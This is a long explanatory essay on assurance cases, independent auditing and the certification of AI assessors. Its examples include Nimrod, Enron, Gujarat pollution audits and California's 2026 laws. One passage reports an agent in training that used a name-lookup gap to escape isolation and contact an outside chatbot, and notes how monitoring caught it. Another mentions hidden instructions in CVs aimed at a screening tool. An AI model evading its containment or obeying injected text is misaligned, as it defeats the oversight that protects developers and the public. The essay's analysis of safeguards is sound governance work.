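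A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The claim may be false, for example if a retailer's full records showed that the tool had rejected 3% of its licensed drivers. The evidence may be bad because the recruiters who judged the 299 people misread some licences. Or the evidence may be good but fail to support the claim because the people tested were experienced staff and the chain mostly hires students. The author can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system, or narrow the claim. If none of these is possible, the defeater should stay visible in the document.

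Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York, rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and parallelograms hold the reasoning for dividing a claim into smaller ones. Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a rival notation, uses different shapes for similar contents. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets out the minimum structure: a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a weak case can comply.

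The argument is the easiest part of an assurance case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for advanced AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Readers can see the test results, but not why failure on those tests means that a skilled attacker with more time would also fail.

### A small case for the screening tool

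The top claim might be that version 4.2 is fit for use in shortlisting warehouse staff at the chain's British depots during 2027. The author divides it into four sub-claims, each with a defeater and evidence invented for this example.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the tool wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants | It rejected none of 299 drawn at random from three other retailers | Those retailers hire experienced staff, and the chain's applicants may describe their qualifications differently |
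| Equal treatment: the tool does not put applicants aged 50 or over at a disadvantage | They reached a recruiter at 94% of the younger applicants' rate, above the 90% limit | If the older applicants were better qualified, similar rates could hide the fact that the tool marks them down |
| Security: applicants cannot raise their scores with hidden instructions | Two experienced testers tried for ten days and failed | Somebody may invent a trick the testers did not know |
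| Human review: recruiters check the tool's recommendations before anyone is hired or turned away | Logs show that recruiters opened every application in a trial | They may have opened the files and agreed with the score without reading them |

The author then has to explain why these four sub-claims are enough. The author might argue that they cover the main ways a shortlisting tool can fail in this process. This argument has its own defeater, which is that the list may be incomplete. For example, no sub-claim covers applicants with disabilities, whose work histories may be unusual for the model.

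Writing the case down also shows where the sub-claims depend on one another. A mediocre accuracy result may be acceptable if recruiters make the final decision, but they can rescue a wrongly rejected applicant only if they see the application. In the trial they opened every application, but the chain might later show them only those the tool passed. An accuracy report and a staffing report could both be correct without either author noticing this dependence.

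The chain can answer the first defeater by repeating the accuracy test on its own past applications. If the chain has deleted those applications, it should limit the top claim to depots that hire experienced staff. When the software company replaces the model, the author has to reopen at least the first three sub-claims. The logs in the fourth row may still show what recruiters did, but not whether recruiters will catch the new model's mistakes.

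### Compared with fixed criteria

An assessor can apply fixed criteria only if somebody has already written them, and no regulator has written a pass mark for every kind of AI agent. The maker of a new agent can still state what it should do, list how it could fail and collect evidence on each possible failure. British safety regulation often works this way. The regulator sets a goal and operators have to show how they have met it, whereas a prescriptive rule only requires them to follow listed steps.

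Assurance cases are hard to compare. If New York had asked employers for assurance cases instead of impact ratios, the researchers who compared 116 audits would have had to read and judge 116 different arguments. Some researchers on AI safety cases have suggested turning successful arguments into standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility that justifies using cases. Their objection seems too strict for the parts of a case that many companies share. A regulator could set the method for measuring wrongful rejections and still leave the company to argue that its tool suits a particular depot.

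The author of a case also usually knows which conclusion their employer wants. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. One proposed remedy is a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. A more modest remedy is to pay someone who gains nothing from the sale to write the defeaters.

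### Do reviewers find the flaws?

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a year after the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished work on the case, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

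The Nimrod is an example of review failing badly, but one example does not show how often this happens. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in all of them, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Three arguments are a small sample, and a fallacy in the document does not mean the system was dangerous. It would be more useful to plant known flaws in cases and count how many the reviewers catch, but few researchers have done this. Such an experiment would be like testing red-teamers on a system with a known weakness.

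Practitioners still rely mostly on review. Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). The most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and checklists. The interviewees preferred these to numerical methods, which they distrusted.

### Putting a number on confidence

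It's tempting to give each sub-claim a probability and calculate the rest. Suppose the head of recruitment is 95% sure of each of the four. If her doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is:

0.95⁴ = 0.81

If she doesn't know how the doubts are related, her confidence in the whole claim could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. It is 80% if no two sub-claims would ever be false together, and 95% if they would all be false together. She can't be more sure of the whole than of any part. She also has to allow for the possibility that a fifth sub-claim is missing, and she can't get a probability for that from test results.

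Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and David Wright worked out a cautious way to combine doubt with a failure rate in *Confidence* (2007). Suppose she is 95% sure that the tool wrongly rejects no more than 1% of qualified applicants. In the remaining 5% of cases she knows nothing, so at worst the tool rejects everyone. The highest chance that it wrongly rejects the next qualified applicant is therefore:

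0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595, or about 6%

Most of that 6% comes from her doubt rather than from the tool's claimed error rate. If the company lowered the claimed rate from 1% to 0.1% and she was still only 95% sure of it, the figure would fall only to about 5.1%. If she became 99% sure of the original claim, it would fall to about 2%. The calculation makes the extreme assumption that a faulty tool rejects everyone, but it shows why a case for a very low error rate needs very strong support.

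More elaborate methods try to carry such numbers through a whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of them in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Small changes to the inventors' own examples made each method give implausible results. The inventors had generally offered a worked example with a sensible-looking result, and had not tested whether systems with higher scores were safer. A case for the screening tool can reasonably include the upper limit from the 299 tests, because it comes from a known sampling method, but "87% confidence" in the top claim deserves much more suspicion.

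### Vehicles, medicine and frontier AI

Some industries use safety cases because testing alone could never be enough. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software architect for driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. To support that by testing alone, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years of continuous driving. So they have to combine tests with arguments about the design, backup systems and limits on where the car may drive. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around a safety case. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended since 2014 that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, submit a safety case when they seek clearance for a new pump. The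 agency had received about 56,000 reports of pump problems between 2005 and 2009.

Researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a developer's safety framework, a company-wide policy, from a safety case, which concerns one system. It suggests that writing an explicit argument would help developers and outsiders spot weaknesses in a risk assessment.

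Feakins and colleagues think much of the later work starts too late. Researchers typically take a finished model, test it for dangerous behaviour and argue that it is safe to release because they found none. An aircraft's safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout its design as well as on tests. A case written at the end can only approve or reject those decisions, and may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a choice already made.

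In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting this work earlier, by requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the company may stop training or hold back the release if the evidence falls short.

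The argument in a safety case would have to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on keeping the model off the internet and monitoring it. Once employees use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Evidence that the isolation worked during research would then matter little, and the case would depend much more on how the model behaves and whether monitoring would catch harmful behaviour.

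One defeater came true on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the settings of the system that translates web names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident disproved the claim that the model could not reach the internet and weakened any claim that staff could intervene in time. It partly supported the claim that monitoring would notice, although one detected escape can't show how many went undetected. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

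An internal advisory group can check OpenAI's decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. The author and the reviewers therefore belong to the same organisation, and only outside review could show whether the reviewers are too easily convinced.

### Where formal proof fits

A mathematical proof can be the strongest evidence in a case, but experts used to need years to produce one for real software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use) in a few weeks.

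The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated what each test was checking as a property of the compiled program, that it finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq verified them, so a reader has to trust the checker and the statement of what it checked, but not Claude's reasoning.

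A proof covers inputs that nobody tried, which no number of clean tests can do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits of Claude's proofs. They cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. Claude also fixed some bugs along the way, and the proofs for the repaired code do not protect a company still running the old version.

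If the screening tool opens CVs with one of these libraries, the proof would be good evidence that a malformed CV cannot crash that part of the tool, provided the company's servers match the model used in the proof closely enough. It would not be evidence that the tool is safe from hidden instructions, because the library could extract the white text perfectly and pass it to the language model, which might then follow it.

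A proof can also be correct and establish the wrong thing. *log who watches the watchers* describes a file-compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that left every file the same size. Such gaps are easy to overlook. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a collection of 161 programming problems with formal statements of what each program should do. They found arguably wrong statements in 80 of the problems, although the people who built the collection had accepted every statement. Some of the 80 may be defensible readings of an ambiguous task, and statements written for a benchmark may be less careful than those for working software. Even so, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to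 prove, which their firm sells help with.

The same difficulty applies to the simple program that sends an application to a recruiter whenever the model rejects someone who ticked the box for a forklift licence. Engineers could prove that the program never misses a ticked box. But if drivers with foreign licences leave the box blank because the form mentions only British ones, the tool can still reject them without a recruiter seeing their applications, even though the proof is correct.

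## Independence and the oversight of assessors

The company that makes a product usually pays the assessor who looks for weaknesses in its assurance case. The maker of the screening tool might ask three firms to quote for an assessment, choose one, and decide a year later whether to hire it again. An assessor who reports that the tool marks down older applicants may lose the client to a firm known for more lenient reports.

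There is a practical reason for the software company to pay for the assessment of its own tool. Suppose 40 retailers want to know whether the tool works. If one pays for an assessment and the result gets out, the other 39 learn it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The software company gains from every sale, so it is willing to pay once for everybody. The usual defence of this arrangement is that an assessor with hundreds of clients will not risk her reputation to please one of them.

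### Enron and the inspectors who followed

Arthur Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms when it audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid the firm $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that left out large debts, which Enron had moved into partnerships created for that purpose. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen staff had shredded documents about the audit as the authorities began to investigate, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. The damage to its reputation came too late to protect Enron's investors.

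Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors. It also created the PCAOB, which registers audit firms, inspects their files, and can fine or ban them. A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so an audit firm cannot cut its funding by switching to another overseer.

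The company still pays its own auditor, however. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out. The four economists knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

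The PCAOB's inspections show that auditing still has serious weaknesses. In 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% for the four largest American firms. These rates do not apply to audits in general, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. An opinion based on too little evidence may also still be correct. But without the inspections, investors would not know that the evidence was insufficient.

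Firms also have a reason to cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff reviewed some of the files again before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in its training exams. Inspectors learn much less about a firm's ordinary work if the firm knows in advance which files they will check.

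### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a more radical change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high potential for pollution have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

The formal rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factories chose and paid them. A typical audit cost a factory about 24,000 rupees, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At 24,000 rupees, some auditors were probably not taking all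 the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The less accurate half received 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit, and the more accurate half received 52,500.

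Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the visits. Of the auditors' readings for airborne particles, 7% were over the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

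Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported more readings just below the limit than the engineers did, so some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more violations under the new system, where plants could no longer dismiss them and someone might repeat their measurements. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

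About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants accounted for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

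Better audits reduced the plants' pollution, but the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. The biggest reductions came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a lenient one will keep finding work, and a randomly assigned auditor whose readings nobody checks can take a bribe. In 2015 Gujarat began using software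 to assign auditors at random across the state, so neither the factories nor the officials choose them.

### Websites that displayed a seal

Factories in Gujarat had to be audited. Where certification is voluntary, buyers also have to consider which companies apply, because a company with something to hide may gain more from a certificate than one that customers already trust. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people keenest on a deal are those who know something bad about themselves that the other side cannot see. Bad drivers, for instance, may want more car insurance than good ones.

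Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy. To measure independently whether a site deserved trust, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

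Edelman reported in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Most sites with the seal were fine, but a shopper who looked for it was more likely to reach an untrustworthy site than one who avoided it.

A certificate is good news about a company only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have one than untrustworthy companies:

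P(certificate | trustworthy) > P(certificate | untrustworthy)

Suppose there are 100 hiring tools on the market, 80 sound and 20 faulty. The makers of 16 sound tools and 10 faulty ones apply for a certificate, and a careless certifier approves them all. Of the 26 certified tools, 10 (38%) are faulty, compared with 10 (14%) of the other 74. The supermarket chain would do better to choose at random from all 100 tools, of which 20% are faulty. If a stricter certifier rejected eight of the 10 faulty tools submitted, only two of the 18 certified tools (11%) would be faulty.

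TRUSTe rarely acted against the companies it certified, which also funded it. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. Esther Dyson, one of TRUSTe's founders, called it "a little too corporate". Edelman suggests that a seal can survive such weak enforcement because the public learns slowly. Reputable companies join first and give the seal a good name, which worse companies can then exploit.

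When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. This reply does not disprove the conclusion, because the 12% may not have been the sites that sent junk mail or spyware. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data, and a site could follow those rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users take a seal as a sign of general good conduct. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

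Adverse selection is avoidable. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, had some value to users. But a certifier that depends on fees earns less if it is strict. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reported that only 600 to 700 sites had the BBBOnline seal, against more than 2,400 with TRUSTe's, and suggested that BBBOnline's laborious review might be the reason.

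### What carries over to AI

Random rechecks would suit the screening tool well. A factory's smoke may change within a fortnight, but if the software company keeps a copy of version 4.2, a second assessor can run the same applications through it and should get much the same scores. Rechecks also deter repeat offenders more than the 20% recheck rate suggests. If rechecks catch every false report they cover, an assessor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89).

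A recheck can catch invented results but not a badly chosen test. Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants to measure and how much of each a factory could emit, but an assessor who tested the screening tool only on simple applications and reported the results honestly would pass every recheck. Bonuses for accuracy could even do harm where the result depends on the tester's skill. If a red-teamer finds a way to trick the tool and the second team does not, a formula that rewards agreement would penalise the better tester.

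Random assignment requires enough assessors who can do one another's work. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms audited the plants, and each audit followed a standard format. An assessor who can judge hiring software may know little about medical scans, so an AI regulator would have to assign assessors at random within each speciality. Some specialities may have only two or three firms.

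Gujarat's regulator could also act on the auditors' reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. If an honest report on a hiring tool went only to the company that made the tool, the company could ignore it.

In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies the central fund would cover, proposed that governments fund evaluators of advanced AI or arrange pooled funding, so that the evaluators would not depend on any one developer. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the proposal. A trade association of retailers could do the same on a small scale by charging every vendor of hiring tools a fee and choosing the assessors itself.

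How far Edelman's result applies to AI certificates depends on who seeks them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate takes much more work to obtain than a website seal, which may put off some companies with poor systems. If large customers demand it from every supplier, companies with good and poor systems will both apply, and the certificate's reliability will depend on how well the certifier tells them apart.

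### Who checks the certifier

For management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, a chain of organisations oversees the assessors. The international standards bodies write the standard but do not certify anybody. A certification body, such as BSI, audits a software company against it. An accreditation body, which in Britain is UKAS, examines the certification body by reading the files on past audits, interviewing staff and sending its own people to watch auditors at work. Accreditation bodies in different countries review one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another.

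Certification bodies for all kinds of management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to sell advice on setting up the systems they certify. In July 2025 the standards bodies added ISO/IEC 42006 for those that certify AI management systems. It sets out what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. The rule on audit length matters commercially because a certification body can undercut its rivals by sending one auditor for two days instead of two auditors for a week, and the certificate would look the same.

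The software company still pays the certification body, and the certification body pays UKAS. But UKAS has no competitor in Britain, so a certification body that dislikes its findings cannot easily switch to a more lenient accreditor. The software company can shop around among certification bodies, and accreditation is meant to exclude the careless ones.

However, accreditation is usually voluntary, so an unaccredited firm can audit the software company and issue it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supermarket chain's head of recruitment should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's, and can check a British certificate on CertCheck, a UKAS website. According to the UK government, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2025.

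### Britain starts with the profession

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to help buyers recognise a good assessor. The first is to certify or register individuals, so that a buyer could check whether the person testing a tool is qualified. The second is to certify processes, which would give a quality mark to, for example, a firm's method of auditing for bias. The third is to accredit whole firms, as UKAS does with certification bodies.

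The chain would learn different things from certified individuals, certified processes and accredited firms. A certified individual has shown she knows how to do the work, but her employer may give her too little time to do it. A certified process should produce similar results whoever carries it out, but a firm could apply it to the wrong question. Accreditation covers how a firm manages its staff and conflicts of interest, so it comes closest to addressing the problem of who pays, but it gives the chain less information about the person who does the work.

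The government decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was not ready for the other two. Many standards for AI processes are new and few firms use them, so a quality mark might suggest that experts agree on a method when they do not. Accreditation needs standards too, and the services vary so much that it would be hard to write general requirements for the firms that sell them. A profession can begin with a code of ethics and a list of skills, which depend less on settled test methods.

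The government thought a regulated professional body might be premature, and suggested starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. Research for the roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to understand law, ethics and the sector they work in as well as the technology, and that there is no clear route for learning all this. Firms mostly train their own staff. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

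The roadmap puts the British market at 524 companies, 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, and forecasts more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. It also counts 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without reconciling that number with the 524. Independent assessors are only a small part of the market, which includes companies that check their own systems or sell tools for doing so. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, so a growing market does not necessarily mean more good assurance.

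To build the profession, the government promised a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that deal with standards and accreditation. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported its launch on 9 June, in partnership with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework, and map the information assessors need from their clients. If the year runs from the launch, these are due by June 2027, and a certificate or register for individuals would come later. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. It sells qualifications, so it stands to gain if employers start to require them.

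The Gujarat experiment gives reason not to expect too much from qualifications. Its auditors had degrees and certificates, and they risked losing the certificates, yet under the old system 29% of their readings were falsely reported as within the limit. Qualifications can reduce ignorance, which may well be the bigger problem in a new field like AI assurance, but they do little to stop an assessor who knows the right answer from misreporting it for fear of losing the client.

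### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on the people who assess AI. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for expert assessors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for some auditors. The table is based on the final texts, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Assessors who want the state to designate them as "independent verification organizations" | Anyone who sells or carries out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law |
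| Compulsory | No | Yes, from 1 January 2029 |
| What the state must do first | Publish criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | Open the register by 1 January 2029 |
| Evidence of skill | The state considers the applicant's staff, methods and expertise in assessing risk | Auditors file their methods and credentials, and must assign people with the right skills, but sit no exam |
| Payment by the company under assessment | Allowed at market rates, if it does not depend on the result | Allowed if reasonable |

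Neither law requires anyone to have an AI system assessed. If the software company wanted an outside test of how accurately its tool ranks applicants, it could hire an unregistered firm even after 2029, because such a test would not be an audit of controls for legal compliance.

Accounts of SB 813 differ partly because the bill changed so much. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises each version. In an early one, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless somebody proved otherwise. A later version included a commission to write safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed the commission and the state standards. The final law also has no presumption of care. A court may treat an audit that followed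 a recognised standard as relevant to a lawsuit, but not as conclusive.

Under the signed law, the state will designate organisations for their expertise in assessing risk, and they do not have to carry out compliance audits to qualify. CIO Dive instead described the law as covering assessments of whether AI complies with state law. The confusion is understandable, because the law defines these organisations as a kind of AI auditor, and defines an AI auditor as someone who does compliance audits. The law takes effect on 1 January, but the state has another year after that to publish its criteria, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

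AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair her judgement, and may not audit a system that she helped to design or run. A firm may not assign somebody who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The auditor must report any gaps in her access, keep her evidence for ten years, and let her employees report misconduct without punishment. An earlier version would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars her from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

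The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as having met its requirements on independence and on what a report must contain. Complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board, which investigates and reports back. This avoids two sets of rules for the same work, but it gives accounting firms an advantage over specialist companies, which have to satisfy the state directly.

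### Should licensing come this early?

Miranda Bogen of CDT told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California lawmakers had tried to require audits first, through several AI bills, but none had become law by July 2026. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of the largest frontier developers. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill that created the register, technology trade groups in California argued that a company's auditor should be a certified professional who faces penalties for misconduct, and called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent".

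The best reason to license assessors early is that honest ones may otherwise go out of business. A Gujarat auditor who spent 40,000 rupees on proper measurements could not compete with one who charged 24,000 and made up the numbers. If AI assurance develops the same way, the cheapest firms will set the price, and clients will come to see a two-day audit as normal. A register from which assessors can be removed gives the state some way to stop this before it becomes customary.

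Critics fear that the state will set methods before anyone knows which ones work. BSA called a state framework for verification organisations premature. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven-member commission in the earlier SB 813 could not have known enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but the UK government, which wants the assurance market to grow, had a similar worry about certifying processes.

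That worry applies much more to rules about testing than to rules about conduct. A rule can forbid an auditor to check her own work or to take a fee that depends on the result before anyone settles how best to measure fairness. AB 1405 mostly regulates conduct. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, and to disclose which ones they use and why they believe their methods are reliable. An auditor with a new and better test could adopt it and update her entry.

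The cost of registration could still favour large firms. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law allows the state to charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of administering it. If 200 auditors split the full estimated cost equally, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. That is trivial for KPMG, but perhaps a third of one person's salary at a company of three researchers.

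In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more likely to warn investors when a company might fail. Losing small firms therefore had some benefit. The same may not hold for AI assurance, where some small firms are specialists who know more about the technology than a large accounting practice does.

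A bigger weakness is that the British and Californian plans leave out most of what Gujarat changed. Companies will still choose and pay their own assessors, and neither government has announced random rechecks. California will rely on complaints to find dishonest auditors. New York City's regulator received few complaints about hiring tools, and a job applicant is even less likely to complain about an audit she has never seen. California's agency can adopt further professional standards for auditors, so it may be able to add rechecks before the register opens in 2029. It might need a new law to extend them to accountants, because of their special treatment.

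## Layered audit of frontier AI developers

A large listed company relies on several layers of checks to keep its accounts accurate. Managers run controls, a separate team inside the company checks them, an outside auditor tests them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. In September 2026 six AI companies agreed to organise the safety of their most capable models in much the same way. An Illinois law will make one of these layers, the outside audit, compulsory from 2028.

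### How the layers work in finance

Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any payment above $10,000. Its payment software blocks larger payments that have only one approval, but a manager can get a $19,800 bill through by splitting it into two payments of $9,900. The company's risk and compliance specialists, who watch how departments use the rule, may notice the pattern. But they work for the finance director and may hesitate to question payments the director wants made.

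Internal auditors can question them more safely, because they report to the board committee. They might check 60 large payments and find that one manager has been giving both approvals, using a colleague's password. The outside auditor has no career in the company to protect and has seen how other companies handle payments, so she may object to a habit that everyone inside considers normal. The directors on the committee can then compare the internal and outside auditors' findings. If both reported the same weakness a year ago and it is still there, the directors can ask the chief executive why.

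The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, described the internal part of this arrangement in 2013 as "three lines of defence". It revised the model in 2020, renaming it the Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and run its controls, the second is the risk and compliance specialists, and the third is the internal auditors. The outside auditor is separate from all three.

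In 2002 internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, found a fraud that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The company had disguised ordinary running costs as investments. The finance director, who was behind the scheme, asked Cooper to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon admitted to a misstatement of $3.8 billion. If Cooper had been able to report only to the finance director, he could have buried her findings.

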